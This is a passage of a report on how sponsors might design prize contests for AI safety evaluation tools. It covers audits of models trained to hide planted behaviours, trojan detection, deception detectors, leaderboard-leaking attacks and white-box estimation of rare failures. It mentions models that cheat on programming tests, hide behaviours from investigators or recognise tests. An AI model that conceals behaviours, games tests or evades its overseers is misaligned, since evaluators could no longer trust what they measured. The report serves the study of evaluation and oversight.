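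A small prize can still be worth offering if it sometimes changes what people do. Suppose there was a 90% chance that each SafeBench winner would have existed anyway. The $250,000 would then be justified under Brennan and colleagues' limit on prize size if the eight benchmarks were together worth more than $2.5 million to the sponsor, or about $310,000 each. That value seems possible for a test as widely used as Cybench, but less so for all eight.

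The weak point in this calculation is the remaining 10%. A prize of $20,000 or $50,000 is too small to get anyone to start a project that needs $1 million. It could get a student to try an idea that costs little, or give a researcher with a half-finished test a stronger reason to clean up the code and publish it.

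## Can a sponsor say in advance what a good measurement tool must do?

A sponsor can set a clear goal for a measurement tool, but any clear goal leaves out something users need. "A reliable evaluation" is too vague to be a goal. Suppose a sponsor offers a prize for the most reliable test of honesty. One team tests whether models state things they know to be false, and another tests whether models hide the reasons for their decisions. Both tests could be excellent, and the judges would have no basis for choosing between them.

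Published tests often have the same problem. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but experts disagree about 48% of those definitions, often including those in alignment benchmarks for qualities such as harmlessness. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures are approximate because reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately.

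Even a well-defined test can mislead if its questions are unrepresentative. Bean and colleagues mention mathematics exams that ban calculators. Exam writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy on these exams, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can handle awkward numbers.

A sponsor therefore needs a condition that two strangers could check and agree on whether a tool had met. The sponsor could require a tool to find properties planted in a model, predict what a model will do in unseen cases, estimate a known quantity with limited computing power, or improve a real decision.

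### Finding planted properties

A contest on planted properties measures how often a tool finds something the sponsor has hidden. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and was further trained not to confess it. An AI investigator then questioned each model using various tools. It made ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

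The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a second AI model to write many varied pieces of text for the target model to continue, and did not look inside the target. Interpretability tools helped with some models and made the investigator less successful with others.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Half of the models had learned it from documents describing it, and half from example conversations. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on the models trained on documents, which implies only about 31% on those trained on conversations. A sponsor who used only the document-trained models might think the problem was nearly solved.

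Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied this effect more closely in *The Model Organism Lottery*, where a "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often whatever the method. They also taught the quirks to a second set of models by training them on the first set's answers. One of the tools they tested was an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's internal activity in words. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the first set and 16.3% in the second. These models had only about a billion parameters, so the gap could differ in larger ones.

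Planting a behaviour can also damage a model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 published test models and found that they had become worse at general conversation and that their written reasoning was less natural. When they retrained these models with a gentler method, one simple interpretability tool improved most on the models that recovered most of their general ability. Careless planting can therefore make a tool look worse than it is, as well as better.

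Wang and colleagues recommend blending the altered model with the original by keeping only a fraction q of the difference between their weights. zxsimon instead exaggerated this difference to expose the trigger in Jane Street's warm-up model. Blending hides little from an entrant who has the original weights, because they could undo it by multiplying the remaining difference by 1/q.

Tools that find planted behaviours may not find faults that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, while natural faults may be more diffuse. The tools that Szablewski and colleagues tested generally did best when they could compare the altered model with a clean one, but a frontier model with a natural fault often has no clean version. A sponsor could make the test more realistic by planting each behaviour in several ways and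 requiring a minimum success rate on the hardest group, not just a good average.

### Predicting behaviour on unseen cases

A prediction contest can use ordinary models because predictions can be scored against the models' recorded behaviour. Stanford's AI Measurement Science group (AIMS) opened one on 1 September 2026. Entrants write code that estimates the probability that a given AI system answered a given question correctly (AIMS, *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*). The code receives the text of the question and a description of the system, including its name, release date, reasoning effort and surrounding software, but it cannot run the system on the question.

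AIMS tests each submission on up to 1,000 recorded answers to questions that are not in the training data. The deadline was 30 November on the competition page but 20 November in AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open*. The listed rewards are a workshop presentation and authorship of a paper on the results, with no cash, so the contest is a better test of the winning condition than of the effect of prize money.

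AIMS uses the Brier score, which is the average squared error of a set of probability forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

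This works well when systems get a fair share of questions wrong, but poorly for rare harms. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of cases, and a tool always forecasts 1%. Its expected score is

0.01 × (0.01 − 1)² + 0.99 × (0.01 − 0)² = 0.0099

This looks excellent next to 0.25, although the tool cannot distinguish a dangerous case from a safe one. Suppose a much better tool examines 10,000 cases, 100 of them harmful. It forecasts a 40% chance of harm for 200 cases, 80 of which are harmful, and a 0.2% chance for the rest. Its score is 0.0068, only 0.0031 better than the useless tool's. Luck could easily hide that difference in a small test. With 1,000 cases, the useless tool would score 0.0070 if seven happened to be harmful and 0.0128 if thirteen were.

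One remedy is to divide each score by the score of the useless forecast and subtract the result from 1. The useless tool then scores 0 and the better one 0.31. This makes the difference easier to see but does not reduce the effect of luck. A sponsor can reduce that effect by including many more harmful cases in the test. But if half the test cases are harmful, entrants will learn to forecast probabilities that are far too high for ordinary use. A case that should get a 50% forecast in such a test should get only 1% when harm occurs in 1% of cases.

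A sponsor could instead let each tool flag 2% of cases and measure what share of the harmful ones it catches. The better tool would catch 80%, and random flagging would catch 2%. A sponsor could also adjust Brier scores for question difficulty, as Forecasting Research's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* does when comparing forecasters. This should help when entrants face different questions, but it does not by itself solve the problem of rare events.

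Good predictions do not require understanding how the model works. An entrant to the Stanford contest could do fairly well by learning that newer systems make fewer mistakes and that certain subjects are hard. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested what interpretability tools add. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict 90 others. Some models were trained to explain their real rule, others were trained to give a false explanation, and the rest were not trained to explain. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

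| What the agent received besides the ten decisions | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Output of relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Output of a sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

Relevance patching estimates how much each part of the input affects the answer. It helped even when the model's explanation was false, but when the explanation was true, asking the model worked slightly better. A sponsor who wants better interpretability tools should therefore pay for improvement over asking the model, not for accuracy alone. The experiment's rules were balanced so that between 40% and 60% of decisions were "yes". This avoids the problem of rare events but makes the task less like a search for rare harms.

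Success at predicting a model's behavior should carry over to natural faults better than success at finding planted properties, provided that future cases resemble the recorded ones. Exam questions are a poor substitute for the situations in which a model might attack strangers, so a sponsor could instead use simulations like those of the Mythos 5 incident and ask entrants to predict in which versions the model would attack. That would test entrants' tools on a real fault, but only one that was already known.

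### Estimating a known quantity

For rare failures, a sponsor can calculate the failure rate with a slow method that uses a lot of computing, then ask entrants to approximate it with much less. The Alignment Research Center's contest on predicting a network's outputs from its weights has this form.

Suppose a model produces dangerous computer code once in a million prompts of a certain kind. If the sponsor runs 100 million prompts, it will see about 100 failures and know the rate to within roughly 10%. An entrant allowed only one million prompts has a 37% chance of seeing no failures. The entrant therefore needs a better method than random testing, such as finding the activity inside the model that precedes a failure and estimating how often it occurs. The sponsor could require entrants to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of two for nine models out of ten.

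The goal is exact, but the sponsor still needs an accurate way to recognise a failure. Suppose a model really fails about once in a million answers. If an automatic checker wrongly labels one safe answer in 100,000 as dangerous, it will report about ten false failures for every real one. The failure rate that the sponsor treats as known would then mostly reflect the checker's mistakes. Some important properties, such as how deceptive a model is, have no agreed quantity to estimate.

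Research on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into features, shows that a sponsor can also choose the wrong quantity to reward. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version of the test, all four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, which researchers would normally consider a good result. But three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. A prize for reproducing the data would have rewarded tools that missed most of the features they were meant to find.

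An accurate estimate of how often a real model fails would be useful even if nobody had planted the fault. A method that works only on small or artificial networks may not help with a frontier model, so a sponsor should test each entry on models of several sizes and check whether its accuracy falls as the models get larger.

### Improving a real decision

A tool may also win by helping somebody do a job better than the simplest alternative. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this standard to sparse autoencoders, in the study that Martian cites. They wanted a task they could describe without mentioning interpretability, and chose detecting harmful requests, including those disguised to get past a model's safeguards. A linear probe, which is much simpler, was almost perfect even on new kinds of disguise. Classifiers that used about 20 autoencoder features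 worked on familiar requests but did distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap.

This kind of test also shows whether people, or the AI agents working for them, can use a tool's output. In *AuditBench*, some tools produced good evidence that the investigator ignored or misread. In a model that cheated on programming tests, one autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Another tool pushed models towards honesty, but it made them confess to faults they did not have, and the investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

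The sponsor must first say how much each kind of mistake costs to score a tool by its effect on decisions. Suppose a company has 100 models, 10 of them dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model costs $10 million, needlessly delaying a safe one costs $1 million, and correct decisions cost nothing.

| | Dangerous models caught | Safe models delayed | Total cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | $29 million |
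| Tool B | 9 of 10 | 36 of 90 | $46 million |

Tool B catches more dangerous models but costs the company more. But if releasing a dangerous model cost $50 million, A would cost $109 million in total and B $86 million, so B would win. Entrants need to know how much each kind of error costs before they start, because a team can often reduce missed faults by accepting more false alarms.

The result also depends on the investigator that uses the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable model might have made better use of the same evidence. A tool that loses one year could therefore win the next without being changed.

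Helping people make the right real-world decisions, such as whether to release a model, would be the best evidence that a tool works on natural faults, but a contest can rarely test this. Developers release few frontier models, and if one causes no visible harm, nobody can be sure that it was safe. Sponsors would therefore have to use simulated decisions, often about models with planted faults, so the problems with planting faults would remain. Past incidents with known causes would be more realistic, but there may be too few for a fair contest.

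### When the target goes out of date

Even a good winning condition can become irrelevant if it is tied to one technique. In 2024 a sponsor could reasonably have offered a prize for the sparse autoencoder with the highest benchmark scores, because many interpretability researchers were working on sparse autoencoders. After getting disappointing results in 2025, Smith and colleagues gave this research lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could achieve similar results in several uses where autoencoders had looked promising.

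By the end of that year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had changed direction more generally. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to work on practical problems, with progress measured on test tasks. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supported the change with an example from Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, where a simple way of altering a model's internal activity worked better than complex methods.

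Another problem with the imagined prize is that the benchmark scores were poor measures of quality. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which some components were random or had to stay close to random values. The best of these versions scored almost as well as the fully trained autoencoders, for example 0.87 against 0.90 on a test of how easily an AI model could interpret the features.

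*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that scores on two standard measures could get worse as an autoencoder received more training. A contest using them might have rewarded a team for stopping early. Chanin also trained four similar designs three times each, changing only the random starting point. On several measures, a different design won each time. A prize for a small improvement in design could therefore have gone to the luckiest team.

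Sparse autoencoders do have uses. Smith and colleagues found them fairly helpful for spotting faults in datasets, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls them "a valuable tool". In one set of *AuditBench* trials, they raised the investigator's success at finding a hidden bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, although other tools reached 14 or 15. But a sponsor that wanted better audits would have been mistaken to pay for better autoencoders.

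A contest that specifies what a tool must do can also admit tools invented after it opened. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method that turns a model's internal activity directly into text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Bazzani and Mossing tested such tools on audit tasks, including catching a model that had silently made something up. Performance on every task improved early in the tools' training, but further training made some audit results worse. A sponsor should therefore use several audit tasks, since the version of a tool that does best on one may not do best on another.

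If a sponsor specifies what a tool must do instead of which method it must use, the prize can stay relevant when researchers come to favor different methods. This would not have prevented the cancellation of the Archon prize, which its sponsor ended after companies made rapid progress without it.

### Exact goals and expert judgement

Some fields suit exact goals better than others. Delaney thinks prizes are most promising for hardware that verifies how AI chips are being used, because people already know what would help and can describe it in technical detail. One example is a device that would let a data centre run AI models but not train them. A sponsor could offer a prize for a working prototype that met standards for cost and quality, or promise to buy a set number of devices. A device that works in a demonstration might still fail against a determined owner. The sponsor could test for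 this by inviting experts to try to defeat the device, and a successful attack would be clear evidence of failure.

Delaney ranks AI control, which includes monitors, between hardware and alignment. Delaney is pessimistic about writing a detailed technical goal for alignment, and also considers policy research a poor fit for prizes. Most measurement tools probably belong in the middle, because a sponsor can specify a test for them but can't be sure the test captures everything that matters.

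A sponsor can announce a broad aim instead of an exact goal, as Martian does, and ask experts to choose the winner. Such a prize still works if methods change, and it can reward qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as whether an explanation would make sense to a regulator. Experts can also refuse to reward an entry that meets the letter of the rules but isn't useful. In an extreme version that Delaney describes, a varied panel of researchers would award a prize of perhaps billions of dollars only if they agreed with great certainty that somebody had solved alignment. Delaney prefers to reward progress along the way, for example with annual prizes for the best papers.

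Judging by panel takes experts' time, and Delaney worries that entrants will try to guess what the judges like and focus on looking good. That risk is greater when the judges must decide before anyone has used the tool. A commenter on Delaney's essay suggested having ten juries look back on each year's work, one jury a year for ten years, each with $10 million to award. That comes to $100 million for each year's work, so covering ten years of work would cost $1 billion.

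A much cheaper version might suit measurement tools. A sponsor could pay half the prize for performance on a fixed test and the other half two years later, to the tool that experts thought had done most to reveal confirmed faults in real models. For a team with a 20% cost of capital, the delay would make the second half worth about 31% less. In return, the sponsor would get two years of evidence about how the tools worked outside the contest.

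## Who can check that a winning tool works?

A sponsor can check a winning tool without outside help if it builds enough test models and plants the faults in them itself. To check the tool on a frontier model, it needs the model's developer to cooperate. That developer may also be paying for the prize or hoping to use the tool.

### How many test models a sponsor needs

If the rules require a tool to detect at least 90% of planted faults, and the sponsor wants 95% confidence that it does, the tool has to find 29 faults out of 29, for the same reason that the Board of Longitude would have needed 29 good watches.

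A tool that detects 95% of faults would find all 29 in this test only 23% of the time, so the sponsor would usually refuse to pay a team that had met the goal. A larger test that allows a few misses gives the sponsor the same protection and is fairer to entrants.

| Faulty models in the test | Misses allowed | Chance that a 95% tool passes | Chance that a 99% tool passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% | 75% |
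| 61 | 2 | 41% | 98% |
| 200 | 12 | 80% | Almost 100% |

A tool that called every model faulty would pass all three tests, so the sponsor also needs to test tools on clean models. If a tool raises no false alarms on 29 clean models, the sponsor can be 95% confident that its false alarm rate is below 10%. But when faults are rare, most of its alarms could still be false. The sponsor would need 299 clean models, again with no false alarms, to be equally confident that the rate is below 1%.

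### Winning by luck

The more teams enter, the likelier it is that a bad tool passes by chance. Suppose a tool has to say whether each of ten models is faulty, and the pass mark is nine correct verdicts. Somebody who tosses a coin for each verdict passes with probability

p = (10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ = 1.1%

The chance that at least one of N such guessers passes is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is about 88% for 200 guessers. Real contests can be much larger. ARC Prize received 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams in 2025. The table shows the chance of at least one false winner if every entry were an independent guess and the pass mark stayed at 90%.

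| Verdicts per entry | 200 entries | 1,455 entries | 15,154 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 20 | 4% | 25% | 95% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6% |

The last column is too pessimistic, because a team's successive entries usually resemble each other. But most entrants do better than guessing, and a mediocre tool is more likely than a coin flip to pass by luck. A tool that is right 70% of the time has a 15% chance of getting at least nine of ten verdicts right, so at least one of 20 such tools would almost certainly pass. If tools had to get at least 27 of 30 verdicts right, the chance that at least one of the 20 would pass falls to 17%.

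A second test on fresh models can screen out lucky guessers, and it adds little work because the sponsor only has to give it to the entries that passed the first. About two of the 200 guessers would pass the first test of ten verdicts. The chance that any of them would also pass a second test of ten is about 2%.

### What fresh test models cost

The largest supply of such models comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, started in 2019. The programme paid research teams to detect trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger activates. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the testers built 19,264 models, most of them small, and planted trojans in about half. For a language model round in April 2024, the testers trained 209 models but used only 24, 12 of them in the hidden test.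 A model with a trojan qualified only if its triggers worked more than 95% of the time and it kept enough of its general ability.

Large models are much more expensive. Adding the triggers to Jane Street's three large models apparently cost about $40,000 in computing, or roughly $13,000 a model. At that rate, 29 faulty models and 299 clean ones would cost over $4 million. The clean models would also need some harmless extra training, or entrants could identify the faulty ones just by detecting that they had been altered.

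A sponsor also needs to test tools on both strong and weak faults. In the April 2024 round, four detectors separated the faulty models from the clean ones perfectly. This is unlikely to have been luck, because if the 12 models were evenly split, a random ranking would do this once in 924 attempts. But when the testers tried the same detectors on models whose triggers worked less reliably, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round, which used models that answer questions about a text, detectors had lost very little accuracy in a similar comparison. A sponsor therefore can't assume that success on strong faults will carry over to weak ones.

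The labels may be wrong as well. Reese and colleagues found that models without planted trojans can pick up accidental weaknesses that look like trojans, for example by associating cows with grassy backgrounds. Flagging such a model counts as a false alarm, although the detector may have found a real fault. The problem is worse for deception, and a bigger test can't fix it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the proposed workarounds seem insufficient on their own.

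### Access to frontier models

A sponsor can run any tool on a model whose weights are public, but if a company keeps the weights private, it decides what outsiders may do with the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access and matches them to the standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

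| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send prompts and read answers and written reasoning, including from versions without safeguards | System prompt, outline of the training data, list of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also train it further on their own data and see the probabilities of its possible next words | Also how the company ran its own evaluations | At least 20 business days |
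| AL3 (white-box) | Also read and change its internal activity, and use their own training objectives | Also full internal reports and details of the training data | More than 20 business days |

A new evaluation usually needs only AL1. Most interpretability tools need AL3, because they work on a model's internal activity. Charnock and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluators had tried white-box access on a closed model. They thought companies could provide AL2, but in practice access often fell well short of even AL1's time requirement. In 2025, for example, the outside evaluators Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

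Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access to their models. Word probabilities may let an evaluator work out a model's size and design, and deeper access could help somebody reconstruct parts of it. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators work on the company's premises or through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers. For a prize, this would protect the company but expose the entrants, whose unpublished tools would run on the computers of a possible customer or competitor. A neutral operator could reduce that risk by running the tools in a sealed part of the company's system and releasing only the scores.

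Even with full access, a test of a frontier model's tendencies may mislead if the model recognises that it is under test.

### The dispute over data retention

A sponsor that tests a company's model over the internet has to send the company its private test items. ARC Prize therefore requires companies to agree not to keep the puzzles or the model's answers after the test (zero data retention). It calls these puzzles "semi-private" because some may still leak, and it keeps a more secret set for its own contest.

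In June 2026, ARC Prize delayed testing Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 because the company's terms conflicted with this rule. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that from 9 June the company keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days, even for organisations that previously had zero retention. Anthropic's reason was that some misuse is visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker tries hundreds of versions of a forbidden prompt. By default, its staff cannot read the stored conversations, and it deletes them after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged them or the law requires keeping them.

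Both sides had a reasonable case. Anthropic could not look for patterns in data it had discarded. ARC Prize had no way to see what happened to its puzzles on Anthropic's servers, and nobody can make a leaked puzzle private again.

Large customers had similar objections. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the policy led Microsoft to restrict its internal use of the models and kept regulated firms such as banks from adopting them. In September, Anthropic announced a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*). Anthropic's software still checks the data for misuse but sends any warnings to the customer. Eligible customers could have zero retention until the system was ready. Anthropic said it had introduced retention for security and had never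 trained its models on business customers' data without explicit permission.

The change only partly restored the old terms. Anthropic's *API and data retention* still requires 30-day data retention for its most capable models, including Fable 5.2, unless the company expressly authorises an exception.

ARC Prize eventually tested Fable 5. Its *Results* page gives the model 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, but no score on ARC-AGI-3. It is unclear what terms the two sides agreed on, or whether the dispute explains the missing score. Time can also limit testing. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), ARC Prize could try that model at only one reasoning setting on ARC-AGI-3 because the testing window was short.

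Retention could be a bigger problem for safety tests than for puzzles. A test item that asks for help with a cyberattack looks like misuse, so a company's systems are more likely to flag it, keep it for longer than 30 days and show it to a human reviewer. A sponsor should get any exception to the retention rules in writing before it announces the contest, because afterwards it would have to choose between exposing its test and disappointing its entrants.

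### Choosing the judge

Automatic scoring treats every entrant alike and is easy to repeat. In TrojAI, the US standards institute NIST asked teams to package their detectors as software that it could run on its own computers, cut off from the internet, against models the teams had never seen. NIST did not send out the test models because people could then have studied them by hand, and the programme's aim was detectors that worked without human help. Research software often breaks when its developers are not there to supervise it, so NIST provided a separate server with a few public models where teams could find such problems before the real test.

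An automatic score is only as reliable as the test that produces it. In the AI Cyber Challenge software, experts rejected many repairs that had passed every automatic test. But experts make mistakes too. Suppose each of three experts makes the right decision 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, perhaps because they trained in the same research group, the panel will be no more accurate than a single expert. A sponsor should therefore choose experts with different backgrounds and have them score entries separately before discussing them.

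Government institutes can handle classified information and do not depend on AI companies for income. Thurnherr and colleagues cite a comparison of nine auditing systems in other industries, in which public bodies, or private auditors they appointed, tended to do more of the testing and judging where the risks were high and the information sensitive. But too much public involvement could make testing less efficient. TrojAI shows that a government can run sealed tests for years. However, IARPA's programme manager, the testers and the contracted teams wrote the programme's final report, so their view that it achieved its core objectives is not independent, although they are frank about where the detectors failed.

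AI reviewers could save experts a lot of time. Suppose an AI model reads 200 entries and passes the 20 it rates highest to human judges, with a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting the entry that deserves to win. If it does reject that entry, and the judges reread 20 of the 180 rejected entries at random, they have only an 11% chance of finding it. Random checks can help the sponsor estimate how often the AI reviewer makes mistakes, but a right of appeal would be a better way to recover a wrongly rejected entry, since the team knows its own entry and has a strong reason to point out an error. The sponsor should also avoid using a reviewer from a company whose own model or tool is in the contest.

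### When the developer has several roles

Suppose an AI company offers $5 million for a tool that detects deception, supplies the test models and plans to use the winning tool. The company wants a tool that works, but it would be embarrassed, and might draw regulators' attention, if the tool found deception in a model it already sells. It could avoid this without breaking any rule, for example by supplying only older models. It could also set the pass mark so high that nobody wins, then learn from the entries without paying the prize. Maskelyne had a similar conflict of interest when he tested a watch that competed with his own method.

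Outside evaluators can also have conflicts of interest, such as auditors whom developers pay directly. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI laboratories, but its policy is to disclose every donor, give donors no access to private puzzles and refuse requests to delay results. Staff and board members with an interest in a laboratory must withdraw from decisions about testing it. An outside academic panel reviews the methods, but not each result. The public can check some of this, such as publication dates, but has to trust ARC Prize about the rest.

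Dividing the roles between the company and an independent body would be safer. The company could hand over the prize money and a range of models before the contest opens, and the independent body could choose among the models, set the pass mark and run the tests. The company could ask that body to withdraw details that would help attackers, but should not be able to stop it from publishing a score. Models from rival companies would also help, because a tool that works only on the sponsor's models is less useful to everyone else.

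### Preventing and settling disputes

The rules should specify the test conditions before anyone enters, including software settings that look trivial. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 under the official conditions. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the model's scores on the public games tripled when the company turned on two features from its own products, one that keeps the model's reasoning between moves and one that condenses long histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives OpenAI's new figure as 38.3%, ahead of the 30.2% that had put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first. ARC Prize has since begun reporting two results, one with the same minimal software for every company and one with features the company designed. GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the minimal software and 99.9% with the company's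 features, so the choice of software would have decided whether it won a prize for reaching 85%.

Sponsors can't foresee every problem, so they should hold practice rounds, as the AI Cyber Challenge did, and change the rules only before the prize round starts. TrojAI at first used a score that heavily penalised confident mistakes, and teams spent a lot of time adjusting how confident their detectors appeared. The programme later switched to a score based only on how well a detector ranked faulty models above clean ones. That change was sensible between rounds, but in the middle of a prize contest it could have changed the winner.

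A second team should then repeat the winning test on fresh models, using only the entrant's software and written instructions. Larcum Kendall's copy of Harrison's watch served a similar purpose. The rules must also limit how far the two results may differ. If a tool detects 95% of faults and each team tests it on 200 faulty models, the results will often differ by as much as four percentage points by chance alone. ARC Prize sets such limits when it checks outside entries. On ARC-AGI-2, it accepts a new score only if the results on public and hidden puzzles are within three points of each other.

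Entrants should have to disclose how their tool works, what data they used and any ties to the companies whose models are tested. The judges should publish misses and false alarms as well as the final ranking. If a tool finds a serious fault in a real model, the judges could tell the developer first and publish after a fixed period, say 60 days. Charnock and colleagues recommend non-disclosure agreements to protect company secrets, so the sponsor has to make sure these agreements do not also cover the result.

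Staged payment gives the sponsor time to find mistakes. For a $1 million prize, it could pay $200,000 after the first test, $500,000 when the second team confirms the result six months later, and $300,000 after a year if nobody has found a serious flaw. For a team whose cost of capital is 20% a year, these payments are worth

$200,000 + $500,000 / 1.2^0.5 + $300,000 / 1.2 = $906,000

The sponsor would have to raise the prize by about 10% to make up for the delay. It could also say in advance how much it would pay an entry that narrowly fails to win, so it does not have to improvise a reduced award like the one in the Tricorder contest.

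People who did not judge the contest should hear appeals, and only on specific grounds: the judges broke a published rule, the software failed for reasons outside the team's control, or a label in the test was wrong. A team whose detector flagged a supposedly clean model could try to show that the model had a fault. If the team succeeded, the judges would have to correct the label and rescore every entry, so the sponsor should hold back most of the money until the appeal period ends.

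## How do entrants game measurement contests, and what limits it?

Entrants can fit a tool to test items they have seen, exploit faults in the scoring software, or satisfy the rules without producing what the sponsor wanted. Some of this is cheating, but much of it comes from honest teams, or their AI assistants, trying to raise their scores. Retesting entries on fresh items stops most overfitting, but it does not help when the software miscounts or the target is badly chosen. Fixing those faults often means changing rules that entrants relied on. The Alignment Research Center ran into all of these problems in 2026 in its White-Box Estimation Challenge, which offered $150,000 in prizes.

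### How repeated submissions leak a test set

A private test set does not stay secret if entrants can submit many times and see their scores. Suppose entrants must identify which of 1,000 models are faulty. A team that changes one answer between submissions can tell from the score whether the change was right, so about 1,000 submissions would reveal every label.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a faster attack that uses only random guesses. The entrant submits many sets of guesses, keeps those that happen to score above half, and combines them by majority vote. If the entrant also reverses the sets that scored below half, the expected accuracy after k submissions on n items is about

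Φ(0.8 × √(k/n))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. With 1,000 items and 500 submissions, the leaderboard would show about 71%. On new models the same entrant would still be right only half the time. At 50 submissions a day, the limit in Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge, this attack would take ten days.

Blum and Hardt's defence, the ladder method, limits what teams learn from each submission. The leaderboard shows a team's new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of one percentage point, a team at 80% that changes one answer in 1,000 sees no difference, whether the change was right or wrong. Blum and Hardt proved that the displayed scores then stay close to the truth even after very many submissions. But honest teams also lose feedback, because the leaderboard hides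 a real improvement from 80% to 80.6%.

Picking the best of many attempts can also inflate a team's score, even if nobody studies the test items. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result, and Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each get a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

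Singh and colleagues also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. In one experiment, training on such data more than doubled a model's win rate on a related test. The site's operators disputed parts of the study and said any company could submit more versions. A prize sponsor could avoid this dispute by giving every team the same number of attempts and publishing all the results.

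### A contest about random networks

In the White-Box Estimation Challenge, entrants write code that receives the weights of a small neural network and estimates the network's average output over random inputs from a normal distribution. Each layer multiplies its inputs by the weights and replaces negative results with zero. The weights are random, so the networks are untrained.

The Alignment Research Center's white-box estimation challenge is relevant to safety because running an AI system many times may not reveal a rare failure. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* gives the example of asking whether a highly intelligent system would undermine human control in unusual situations. Such a system might recognise a test and behave well in it, so the Center wants methods that work out the answer from the weights. It hopes to solve the problem for random networks first, then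 adapt the methods to each step of training. Its earlier methods beat sampling on wide networks but broke down as networks got deeper.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) describes the goal of this work as estimating the probability of a catastrophic failure without having seen one, then training the model to lower that estimate. This training would reward a model for misleading the estimator as well as for becoming safer, so a weakness in the estimator would matter much more than it would in a contest.

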